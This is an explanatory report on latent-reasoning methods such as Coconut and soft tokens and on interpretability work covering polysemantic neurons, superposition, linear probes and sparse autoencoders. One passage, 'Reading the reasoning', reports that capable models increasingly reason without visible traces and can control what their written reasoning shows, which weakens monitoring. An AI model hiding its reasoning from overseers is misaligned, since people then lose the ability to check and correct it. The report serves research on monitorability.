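Attention lets the layers of a language model read stored internal vectors from earlier positions in the text, so when the model processes a new token, it can still use its earlier work on the question and on every token since. The final hidden vector also contains no information that the text lacks, because the model computed it from that text and could compute it again. Sampling a token can therefore lose finished computation but not information about the question.

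The amount of lost work depends on the layer. In a 32-layer model, layer 21 at a new position can read what layer 20 produced at earlier positions, but not what layers 21 to 32 produced there. Attention therefore never carries a result to a lower layer, so no result can pass through more than 32 layers in a row this way, however long the text is. The last layer's output affects later steps only through the sampled token. For a calculation that needs 50 layers in succession, the model has to put an intermediate result into one or more tokens so that layer 1 can start from it.

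### Two ways to avoid choosing a token

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, connected the last layer directly to the first. Their method, Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), works as follows:

1. The program places a marker after the question to start the latent reasoning.
2. The model computes its final hidden vector at that position.
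3. The program skips the output layer and gives the model this vector as its next input.
4. The model repeats steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, such as six.
5. The program adds a closing marker, and the model writes its answer in ordinary tokens.

The model has to learn to use such inputs. Training starts with ordinary written solutions. The researchers then replace the first written step with one or two continuous steps, then the first two written steps, and so on until no written reasoning is left. The training loss covers only the remaining text, so a continuous vector doesn't have to encode the sentence it replaced, as long as it helps the model predict what follows. Training is slow because each continuous step needs the result of the one before, so the model can't process them all at once.

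The second method, *Soft Thinking* (2025), needs no training:

1. The model computes the probabilities for the next token as usual.
2. The program keeps the most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1.
3. It averages the tokens' embeddings, weighted by these probabilities, to make a soft token.
4. The model receives the soft token as its next input.
5. When the marker that ends the reasoning becomes the most probable token, the model switches to ordinary tokens for its answer.

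A soft token is always an average of token embeddings, whereas Coconut can feed back any vector that the last layer produces.

According to *Soft Thinking*, the method improves accuracy on maths and programming tests and shortens the reasoning, because the model can explore several lines of reasoning in parallel. Researchers still use both methods as baselines, for instance in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026).

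### Searching a graph

*Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) makes the theoretical case for holding several candidates at once. In its task, the model receives a list of arrows between points, a starting point and two possible destinations. The model must identify the only destination that can be reached from the starting point by following the arrows.

Suppose arrows lead from A to B, from A to C, from B to D and from C to E, and the possible destinations are E and F. A model that writes down one point at a time has to choose between B and C. If it chooses B, it gets to D, which is a dead end, and has to go back. A continuous vector can instead be the sum of the embeddings of all the points reached so far, scaled to length 1:

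| Continuous steps | Vector |
|---|---|
| 0 | A |
| 1 | (A + B + C) / √3 |
| 2 | (A + B + C + D + E) / √5 |

The embeddings have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so the final vector's dot product is 1/√5 (about 0.45) with E and 0 with F. The model therefore outputs E.

Zhu and colleagues proved that two layers are enough for each step. The first layer copies each arrow's start and end points to the marker that follows the arrow in the prompt. The second layer compares the current vector with every arrow's start point and adds the arrow's end point if the vector includes its start point. A threshold then removes small unwanted weights and makes the remaining weights equal.

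The search takes about as many steps as the graph's diameter, which is the largest number of arrows on the shortest route between any two connected points. For a model that writes tokens and has a fixed number of layers, the best known method takes a number of steps proportional to n² for n points. With 1,000 points and a diameter of 10, the search takes about ten steps, while the token method takes on the order of a million. Nobody has proved that token-based reasoning needs so many, though, so the real gap could be much smaller. Zhu and colleagues also cite a proof that a model can solve the task if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length.

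The construction needs three separate dimensions for every token in the vocabulary, so a vocabulary of 100,000 would take more than 300,000 dimensions. Nearly orthogonal embeddings could reduce that number, but the points in the sum would then interfere with one another, as features in superposition do. The signal also weakens as the search spreads. With 100 reachable points, each one's dot product with the vector is only 0.1.

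The researchers also trained a two-layer model with 768 dimensions on graphs that take three or four steps to search. With continuous steps, it was almost always right. A model of the same size that wrote out its reasoning was right about 75% of the time, and one with 12 layers was right 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The training examples showed only one correct route per graph, but the continuous vectors also overlapped with reachable points on other routes. At the first step, arrows from reachable points received on average about 50 times as much attention as other arrows. By the fourth step, the ratio was about 2.4, and attention was concentrated on the correct route.

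### Soft tokens in ordinary language models

An ordinary language model receives only one token at a time in training, so it may be unable to use a mixture of tokens. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, tested this on QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, at nearly a million steps as it worked on competition maths problems. They compared its predictions after the soft token, the most probable token alone and the second most probable token alone. The soft token led to almost the same predictions as the most probable token, whereas the second most probable token usually led to very different ones.

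Since one token dominates most soft tokens, the researchers also made more balanced mixtures, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 for two tokens that led in different directions. They followed each mixture through the network with the logit lens, which applies the output layer to the hidden vectors of earlier layers to see which tokens score highest. Both tokens influenced the results in the first two or three layers. After that, the first token's continuations dominated and the second's faded.

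Wu and colleagues then compared three ways of choosing the next input on eight tests of maths, science and programming. The table shows the average accuracy of each.

| Model | Most probable token | Sampled token | Soft token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.6% | 78.5% | 72.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.6% | 82.4% | 80.1% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 76.9% | 83.0% | 79.2% |

Soft tokens did worse than sampled tokens with all three models, contrary to the results in *Soft Thinking*. The researchers attribute this to the model following the top token at every step, which keeps reinforcing its first line of reasoning, much as always choosing the most probable token would.

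Wu and colleagues added randomness to soft tokens by adding a random number, drawn from the Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each token's probability and then applying softmax again. Picking the token with the highest total would be the same as ordinary sampling, but the softmax gives a mixture centred on that token. They report that this version performed better than both plain soft tokens and sampled tokens. When the softmax temperature is low, however, the mixture is close to a single randomly drawn token, so some of the improvement over plain soft tokens probably comes from bringing back the random choice.

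Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, also studied QwQ-32B. At every fiftieth step of its reasoning, they replaced the soft token with its most probable token and compared the hidden vectors that the two inputs produced. The average cosine similarity was 0.996, so the two inputs had nearly the same effect inside the model.

The soft tokens contained very little of the alternatives, so this doesn't show that the model ignores them. The mixing weights had an average entropy of 0.18 nats (0.26 bits), about the same as two tokens with weights of 0.96 and 0.04. At a typical step, one token had nearly all the weight. Some steps were much less certain, but even there the choice was often between prepositions or between punctuation marks such as "(" and "{", not between ways of solving the problem.

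The 0.6 and 0.4 mixtures are a better test of whether a model can use alternatives. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues ran a similar test on a smaller model, Pythia-1B, with equal mixtures of randomly chosen tokens. Measured with the logit lens, the model's uncertainty about the next token fell sharply in the last layers. This drop developed gradually during training, and uncertainty stayed high in a copy of the network with random weights. Next-token training therefore seems to teach a model to settle on one interpretation. But randomly chosen tokens rarely share a sensible continuation, so this test is weaker evidence of how a model would treat two real alternatives.

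### Whether Coconut uses its continuous steps

Hao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on school maths problems (GSM8k) and on ProsQA, a graph-search task written in sentences with invented words. In ProsQA, the model is given a list of statements like "every dax is a wug" and must answer a question such as whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple.

| Method | GSM8k | ProsQA |
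|---|---|---|
| Answer without reasoning | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Coconut's training stages, no continuous steps | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Coconut's training stages, filler tokens as steps | 24.1% | 96.6% |

Coconut beat written reasoning by almost 20 points on ProsQA, mostly because its training gradually removed the written steps. A model that went through the same training stages without continuous steps scored only 1.5 points lower than Coconut. The continuous steps helped more on the maths problems, where they added 12.5 points. Coconut still scored almost nine points below written reasoning there, but it generated only about a third as many tokens.

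Hao and colleagues looked for several candidates in the continuous vectors by interrupting the reasoning and having the model continue in words. In one example, after one continuous step, the most likely next concept had a probability of only 0.33. After two steps, the model gave 0.87 to a concept on a different branch, so its choice was not fixed after the first step. But the example doesn't show that the second step used the alternatives in the first vector, because any language model gives some probability to several continuations before it samples one.

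Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested this by removing the continuous steps from trained models. Their fine-tuned GPT-2 answered 99.0% of ProsQA questions correctly both with and without the steps. Three newer models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, lost at most one percentage point without the steps. The hidden vectors also favoured the final answer from the first step onwards. In a model that wrote out its reasoning, they favoured each intermediate concept in turn. The fine-tuned models had apparently learned to work out the answer while reading the question, and the continuous steps only repeated that answer.

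Models that learned a simplified version of the task from scratch, with a vocabulary of 40 tokens, did depend on the steps. Their vectors put the most weight on the correct next point, but also substantial weight on its neighbours on wrong routes.

| Model | With continuous steps | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 2 layers, 768 dimensions, from scratch | 94.5% | 13.8% |
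| 2 layers, 768 dimensions, from scratch (average of three runs) | 96.0% | 30.9% |
| 12 layers, 320 dimensions, from scratch (average of three runs) | 72.4% | 70.0% |

Without the steps, the two-layer model scores well below the 50% that guessing between two answers would give, so removing the steps must do more than take away useful reasoning. The input is probably so unfamiliar that the model often gives neither answer, which makes the drop larger than the steps' real contribution.

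The last two rows compare models with about the same number of parameters. The wide, shallow model solved nearly all the problems and needed its continuous steps, while the narrow, deep one did worse and barely used them. Models with 64 dimensions or fewer scored at most 68.3%, even with 12 layers. The construction by Zhu and colleagues would need more than 120 dimensions for 40 tokens. A trained network doesn't have to follow that construction, but the results fit its prediction that a vector needs many dimensions to hold many candidates.

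Pretraining on ordinary text can't fully explain why the fine-tuned models took a shortcut. Some models trained from scratch first learned to solve the task with written reasoning and still held several candidates at once after switching to continuous steps.

### Training with soft tokens

A model may need practice with soft tokens before it can benefit from them. In *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) trained models to use soft tokens through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each problem many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The attempts have to differ, but with plain soft tokens they would all be identical, so the researchers added random noise to the soft tokens in each attempt.

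They measured single-answer accuracy and pass@32, the share of problems for which at least one of 32 attempts was right. The figures below are for Llama 3.2 3B, trained on one maths dataset (MATH) and tested on 500 problems from the same collection.

| Training | Single answer | At least one of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary tokens | 49.1% | 78.7% |
| Soft tokens with noise | 44.5% | 82.2% |
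| Nearly single tokens with noise | 48.5% | 81.5% |

Across all the models and datasets, the three kinds of training gave similar single-answer accuracy, but training with noise usually did better when the model had 32 attempts. In this example, training with noise mainly preserved the variety the model already had, while training with ordinary tokens lost some of it.

These gains can't come from passing richer vectors between steps, because every model in the table reasoned in ordinary tokens during the test. Reasoning in ordinary tokens at test time generally worked best, whatever the training method. The last row also shows that adding noise to almost pure single-token embeddings preserved variety nearly as well as adding it to mixtures.

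Two later methods use soft tokens at test time as well. *SofT-GRPO* (Zheng, Gu and colleagues, 2026) adds Gumbel noise to the log-probabilities, which lets training adjust the probability of several tokens at each step. *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2026) presents Soft Latent Thinking, which replaces the output layer during reasoning with a smaller one that mixes about 12,000 learned vectors instead of some 150,000 token embeddings. The learned vectors start as copies of common tokens' embeddings but can change in training, so a reasoning step no longer has to be a mixture of token embeddings.

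The table shows average scores on five maths tests for the same model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training and reasoning | Single answer | At least one of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training, ordinary tokens | 58.09% | 83.23% |
| Reinforcement learning, ordinary tokens | 61.28% | 82.39% |
| SofT-GRPO | 61.39% | 85.18% |
| Soft Latent Thinking | 57.32% | 86.22% |

Across the three models that Zheng and colleagues tested, SofT-GRPO scored on average 0.13 points higher than reinforcement learning with ordinary tokens for single answers and 2.19 points higher over 32 attempts. The first difference is negligible, and the second is more promising. However, two of the five tests have only 30 problems each, and solving about three more of those problems would be enough to produce the second difference.

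Soft Latent Thinking found a correct answer within 32 attempts more often than the other methods, but with one attempt its accuracy was almost four points below that of ordinary reinforcement learning and slightly below that of the model with no extra training. This contradicts the abstract by Koriagin and colleagues, which says the method improves results for every number of attempts.

A higher score over 32 attempts is useful only if there is a way to pick out the right answer. A programmer can run tests on 32 versions of a program, but a maths problem may have no such check. A common substitute is to take the most frequent answer. With this rule, SofT-GRPO scored 75.5% over 32 attempts on the same five tests, compared with 75.4% for the model with no extra training.

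Coconut also needs a source of variety, because its hidden vector doesn't come with probabilities to sample from. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* (You, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests two sources, adding noise to the continuous vectors and randomly switching off some of the network's neurons. One model with a billion parameters solved 44.5% of the school maths problems in a single run without randomness. With neurons switched off at random, at least one of 16 runs was right for 64.9% of the problems. For another model with four billion parameters, the share rose only from 37.5% to 39.7%. Continuous steps also provide no probabilities for ranking the attempts, so the researchers had to train a separate model to score them.

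### Whether sampling a token stops errors from building up

Choosing one token might remove small errors, as rounding to a whole number can. The closest evidence comes from *THINKROUTER* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which uses a soft token when the most probable token's probability is above a threshold and samples an ordinary token otherwise. For four models, this raised average accuracy on three maths and science tests by 5.6 to 13.8 points over Soft Thinking.

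Xu and colleagues suggest that a soft token made of several unlikely alternatives is noisy, and that this noise builds up over successive steps until the model becomes confident in a poorly supported answer. They found that reasoning with soft tokens usually contained fewer uncertain steps when it led to a wrong answer than when it led to a correct one. This fits their explanation, but they didn't measure the noise or show that it accumulates. Their results also fit Wu and colleagues' explanation that soft tokens fail because they remove random choice. Switching between soft and sampled tokens at random also beat Soft Thinking in most cases, as either explanation would predict.

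The mixtures may not be necessary, because at steps above the threshold the top token often makes up most of the soft token. The paper's four baselines did not include using the top token alone at these steps and sampling at the others. A more direct test of error accumulation would be to add a small error to a continuous vector and check whether it grows and whether sampling a token removes it.

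Sampling can also make errors permanent. In experiments by Hao and colleagues, models that wrote out their reasoning sometimes followed a wrong branch to a dead end and then invented a connection that wasn't in the question. Continuous reasoning can also remove small errors without reducing the vector to a single token, as the threshold in the graph-search construction does at every step.

### Reading the reasoning

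A person or a monitoring program can read sampled text, but not a continuous vector. Soft tokens are a partial exception, because a program can list the tokens in each mixture. Hao and colleagues also applied the output layer to Coconut's vectors for a maths problem and found intermediate values from the calculation. But Coconut's training doesn't require its vectors to correspond to words, so this method may miss much of what they contain.

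Written reasoning is an incomplete record, because later steps also use the stored internal vectors. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the most capable models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that the ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining. Still, the institute says other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning as a check on models, and a developer who switched to continuous steps would give up that check.

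## Why single neurons do not match single concepts

To check a model without relying on its written reasoning, a person has to interpret its hidden vectors. The simplest way is to take one neuron (one entry of a hidden vector) at a time, look at the inputs that give it a high value, and name the concept they share. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) explains that if this worked for every neuron, understanding a whole network would be no harder than describing its neurons and their connections.

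Reading each neuron as a single concept assumes that every feature direction is a one-hot vector. If "has feathers" has the direction (0, 1, 0, 0), only the second of the four neurons represents it. Each concept then has its own neuron, though the hidden vector need not be one-hot, because several concepts can be present at once.

Many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated features. There is still some reason to expect neurons to match single concepts, because functions such as ReLU act on each neuron separately, so the neuron axes differ from other directions in the space. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron in the paper's own small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean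 text. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) reports that neuroscientists have found something similar in brains, which they call mixed selectivity.

Whether two inputs are unrelated is partly a matter of judgement. Cats' faces and car fronts both have two round shapes side by side, so a neuron that responds to both might be detecting something simpler than either. It is much harder to think of one concept that covers both Korean text and web requests.

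### How many neurons have a short description

In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 wrote and scored a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. The vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000, or about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8, which means that by GPT-4's estimate they account for most of what the neuron does when it is most active.

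Some of the other 99.7% of neurons may also represent single concepts, since GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, and a neuron could represent a concept that people have no word for. But 0.3% may also be too high. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested whether a neuron responds to all the texts that refer to the proposed concept and to no others, and whether the model uses the neuron to process that concept. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little or no causal effect on how the model processed the concept.

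A word with several meanings can make a neuron seem to represent more concepts than it does. A neuron that responds to the word "bank" seems to combine finance with rivers, although it may only detect the word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that earlier measurements of polysemantic neurons did not check for this. Ambiguous words can't explain a neuron that responds to both citations and Korean. *NeuronScope* (2026) reports that, in three open language models, separating a neuron's different patterns gives explanations that match its activity better than a single-pass explanation does.

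### More features than neurons

The best-known explanation is superposition, since a layer that stores more features than it has neurons can't give each feature its own neuron.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, tested this on a small language model trained on children's stories. In each layer they studied, at most 8 of the 8,192 neurons can be active at once, and most neurons have a clear meaning. The researchers then trained an ordinary layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of these layers. Each original neuron's activity was spread mostly across about 20 neurons in the smaller layer, and each neuron in the smaller layer mixed about 150 original ones. One neuron in the smaller layer combined signals for body parts after "own", verbs after "they", the words "again" or "in" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon".

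Squeezing many features into fewer neurons can therefore produce the kind of mixture researchers see in ordinary models. But the small layer was copying a layer that already had clear, sparse features, so the experiment can't show that ordinary models have such features.

### Rotated directions

Neurons can also be polysemantic when a layer has a dimension for every feature. Suppose a two-neuron layer stores two features, one along each neuron's axis. Rotating both feature directions by 45° turns them into (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), so each neuron's activation now depends on both features.

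| Features present | Neurons, before rotation | Neurons, after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| First only | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Second only | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Both | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

After the rotation, the second neuron has the same value for either feature alone, and the first neuron is at 0 both when neither feature is present and when both are. Anyone reading the neurons separately would call them polysemantic. But the two feature directions are still at right angles, so a decoder that takes the dot product with each direction recovers both features exactly. When both features are present, the neurons are at (0, 1.41), and each dot product is 0.71 × 1.41 = 1. Shi and colleagues use this example to argue that researchers should define superposition by the overlap between feature directions, not by how neurons respond.

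Applying a ReLU to the rotated vector does lose information. The vector for the second feature alone becomes (0, 0.71), and the same decoder reads both features as 0.5. Aligning features with neurons avoids this loss, so training can favor that alignment. Without a function that acts on each entry separately, there is no reason to expect features to align with the entries.

A researcher can undo this kind of mixing completely by finding the right rotation. But with five features in two dimensions, no rotation gives each feature its own neuron, because there are only two neurons.

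### Mixing by accident

Training can put two features on one neuron even when other neurons are free. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) call this incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, and an earlier report on the work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains how it happens in a toy network.

The network has to reproduce n features using m hidden neurons, where m is at least n. It starts with random weights, and training penalises hidden activity. For each feature, training increases every weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty reduces every weight by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink to zero, until a single neuron represents the feature, usually the one that started with the largest weight.

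Suppose one neuron starts with the largest weight for both "dog" and "aeroplane". If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and training shrinks at least one of the weights. If the signs are opposite, a ReLU at the output can separate the features, as in the earlier example of two features in one dimension. The shared neuron then causes no error, so training does not change it.

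In a layer with m neurons and n features, two given features have their largest weights on the same neuron with probability 1/m, and those weights have opposite signs half the time. There are about n²/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of neurons shared in this way is about n²/(4m). For 256 features, that is 64 neurons in a layer of 256 and four in a layer of 4,096. Experiments with layers in this size range agreed fairly well with the formula.

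Adding neurons is an inefficient way to prevent this. For n features, reducing the expected number of shared neurons to one takes n²/4 neurons, or 250 billion for a million features. The researchers instead suggest splitting a shared neuron into two copies, halving the outgoing weights, adding a little noise to the incoming ones and training further. They hope each copy will then keep one feature, but they had not tested this.

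The toy network's training data never contain two features at once, so features can share a neuron without harming performance. A commenter on the report predicted that the effect would mostly disappear if features often occurred together. The researchers agreed that this matters, but replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together. The penalty on activity is also uncommon in practice, although the later paper finds that noise in the neurons can have the same effect. Nobody has measured how much of the mixing in real networks is accidental.

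### One active neuron at a time

Forcing a network to use a one-hot code, in which only one neuron can be active at a time, rules out superposition because no two active features can overlap. But when Bricken and colleagues trained language models this way, individual neurons were still polysemantic.

They explain the result with a single neuron that is either on or off. The input always has exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature determines a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly in a quarter of cases. In the rest, it has to give the other three tokens a probability of 1/3 each. Its average cross-entropy is

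¼ × 0 + ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always has two equally likely tokens left, so its loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron.

This follows from how little a one-hot code can hold. Without the neuron, the loss would be ln 4, or about 1.39, and the neuron can lower it by at most the information its state carries. Two states carry the most information when they are equally common, which is ln 2, or about 0.69 (one bit). A neuron that fires on A alone is off three quarters of the time, so its state carries only about 0.56.

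In a larger layer with one active neuron, the same limit makes single-concept neurons almost useless. Suppose 1,000 neurons must distinguish a million equally common features. If each neuron covers 1,000 features, the loss is ln 1,000, or 6.9. If 999 neurons cover one feature each and the last covers the rest, the loss is 13.80, compared with 13.82 for a model with no information about the feature.

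The advantage of mixing depends on how common the features are. If A occurs 70% of the time and the others 10% each, a neuron for A alone gives a loss of 0.33 and a neuron for A and B gives 0.44, so training favours the neuron with one meaning. Mixing also has no advantage when there are enough neurons for every feature. But if only one neuron is active at a time, that neuron has to represent everything relevant about the input. Twenty independent yes-or-no features would then need about a million neurons, one for each combination.

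The loss function matters too. The table adds the squared error between the predicted probabilities and the correct one-hot vector.

| The neuron fires on | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| A | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| A and B | 0.69 | 0.50 |

When k equally likely tokens remain, cross-entropy is ln k and squared error is 1 − 1/k. Averaged over all inputs, squared error depends only on how many groups the features fall into, so splitting four features one against three is as good as two against two, whereas cross-entropy is lower for two against two. If some features matter more than others, squared error can even favour monosemantic neurons, which each represent one concept. Because language models are trained with cross-entropy, Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing a model's design can't make all its neurons monosemantic. They turned to sparse autoencoders,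 which are trained with squared error.

### Networks built to be sparse

Other researchers have limited activity less strictly. The softmax linear unit, an activation function from 2022, multiplies each neuron's value by its softmax weight, so large values suppress small ones. With only two neurons, values of 3 and 1 become 2.64 and 0.12. The function made more neurons interpretable, but Bereska and Gavves note that it made others less interpretable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) attributes this problem to the normalisation step that follows, which can let overlapping features through.

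In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI limited the connections between neurons instead. They trained language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated computations.

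They then looked for the smallest part of the network that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. These parts, called circuits, had about one sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models with the same overall loss. In the quotation-mark circuit, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

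In another circuit, the model estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting a new mistake is better evidence for an explanation than finding a small circuit. However, the researchers hand-picked circuits that seemed simple.

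Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the best models. Some neurons in the sparse models also remained polysemantic, especially in circuits for harder tasks.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested how much of a weight-sparse transformer people can describe. They set one nonzero weight at a time to zero, recorded which predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. A rule passed if it captured at least 75% of the weight's effect and applied to no more than half of the text.

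| Model | Rule passes on the original text | Rule passes reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's weight-sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model of the same design | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

In the fairest comparison, between the two story models, sparsity raised the share of weights with a reliable short rule about sixfold. Still, 85% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model have no such rule, and even among the weights with the largest effects, only about a quarter have one.

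The model with 8 active neurons out of 8,192 uses much less compute than an ordinary one. Korznikov and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe a neuron from the texts that activate it most, then use that description to pick out other texts that activate it. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 256 | 56.5% |
| Ordinary, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 60.5% |
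| Ordinary, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 66.7% |
| Sparse, 8 active | 8,192 | 86.6% |

Making the ordinary model 32 times as wide helped much less than limiting how many neurons could be active at once. However, the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons to reach the same loss. Allowing eight active neurons instead of one avoids much of the capacity problem, since a choice of 8 neurons from 8,192 can carry about 89 bits, compared with 13 for a choice of one.

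Bricken and colleagues' argument still applies if there are more features than the neurons can separate, and simple children's stories may not contain that many. The test also favoured texts that activate a neuron strongly, so it could miss weaker responses to something unrelated.

Neurons can be useful despite their mixed meanings. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that circuits made of ordinary neurons explained a model's behaviour as well as equally small circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features. A neuron that responds to both citations and Korean may cause little confusion in a circuit for one English sentence, because only one of its meanings is likely to apply. Someone who wants to know whether a model is representing a particular concept across all kinds of text can't rely on context to rule out the neuron's other meanings.

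## Finding concept directions in a trained network, and how far to trust them

Nobody knows the features of a trained network or their directions, so researchers have to estimate both from the hidden vectors the network produces on many inputs. They don't have to do this in a toy model, where they choose the features and can look up the direction the network gave each one.

### Linear probes

A linear probe looks for a concept that someone has named in advance. To build one for "is in French", a researcher takes these steps:

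1. Collect texts and label each one as French or not.
2. Run the network on each text and record the hidden vector h at one layer.
3. Leave the network unchanged, and train a readout direction v and a constant b so that 1 / (1 + exp(−(v·h + b))) is close to 1 for French texts and close to 0 for the rest.
4. Measure the probe's accuracy on new texts.

The readout direction isn't always the feature direction. In the earlier example, "cat" had the direction (1, 0), "happy" had (0.6, 0.8), and the exact readout for "cat" was (1, −0.75). Adding that readout vector to the network's activity to strengthen "cat" raises "cat" by 1.56 but lowers "happy" by 0.94. A better estimate of the feature direction is the average hidden vector of texts with the concept minus the average of texts without it. That difference is exactly (1, 0) if the two concepts occur independently, but it includes some of the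 "happy" direction if texts about cats are happier than others.

A probe can also be accurate for the wrong reason. If most of the French texts are recipes, a probe for French may detect recipes instead. A linear probe that performs poorly does not show that a concept is absent, since a ReLU decoder can recover two features from one number when no linear decoder can. Shi and colleagues therefore recommend stating the kind of decoder, the accuracy required and the distribution of the features with any such result.

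### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only the concepts that someone thinks to test. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions without labels and rewrites each hidden vector as a sum of a few of them. Papers usually call the dictionary's entries "features", but an entry may not match a feature that the network represents, so this report uses separate names for the two.

For each entry i, the encoder computes a value from a readout direction eᵢ and a constant aᵢ:

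fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·h + aᵢ)

The decoder multiplies each value by the entry's direction dᵢ and adds the results to a constant vector c:

ĥ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

Training adjusts all of these to minimise

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ (f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + … + f_F|d_F|)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Without the lengths |dᵢ|, training could shrink the penalty just by making the values tiny and the directions long.

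Suppose the dictionary has three directions in a plane, 120° apart, with the first at (1, 0). The readout directions are the same as the dictionary directions, every aᵢ is −0.1, c is zero and λ is 0.1. For h = (0.9, 0.1), the dot products are 0.9, −0.36 and −0.54, so the encoder outputs (0.8, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is (0.8, 0). The squared error is 0.02 and the penalty is 0.08, so the loss is 0.10.

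A sparse autoencoder translates a dense code into a sparse one, a long list of numbers that are mostly zero. Unlike in a one-hot code, several entries can be active at once.

Bricken and colleagues chose this simple encoder partly because it resembles a layer of a language model. They worried that a stronger method, such as sparse optimisation, might recover features that the network cannot access.

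### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on eight billion activity vectors and studied one with 4,096 entries most closely.

One of its entries responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the entry and 98% of those that activate it strongly. No single neuron responds to Arabic script in the same way. The entry's direction has sizeable weights on at least 27 neurons, and the neuron whose activity matches it best responds to a mixture of other languages.

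The researchers then set the entry to zero, which made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. When they gave the model the numbers 1 to 10 and held the entry at its highest observed value, the model continued in Arabic script. The autoencoder's training used no information about the model's output, so these effects are independent evidence that the entry matters to the model's computation.

To check more typical entries, one researcher rated 162 entries and neurons without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't guess what it represented. The median dictionary entry scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The researchers also trained an autoencoder on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. It mostly found entries that represented single tokens or that nobody could interpret, so the richer entries must reflect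 something the model learned.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then in commercial use. The three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries, with fewer than 300 active in each on an average token. One entry responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in pictures as well as in text, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Others respond to abstract concepts such as sarcasm, errors in code and deception.

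Changing entries, including those for deception, power-seeking and bias, changed what Claude wrote in ways that matched the entries' descriptions. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into such entries, because a model that represents lying doesn't necessarily lie.

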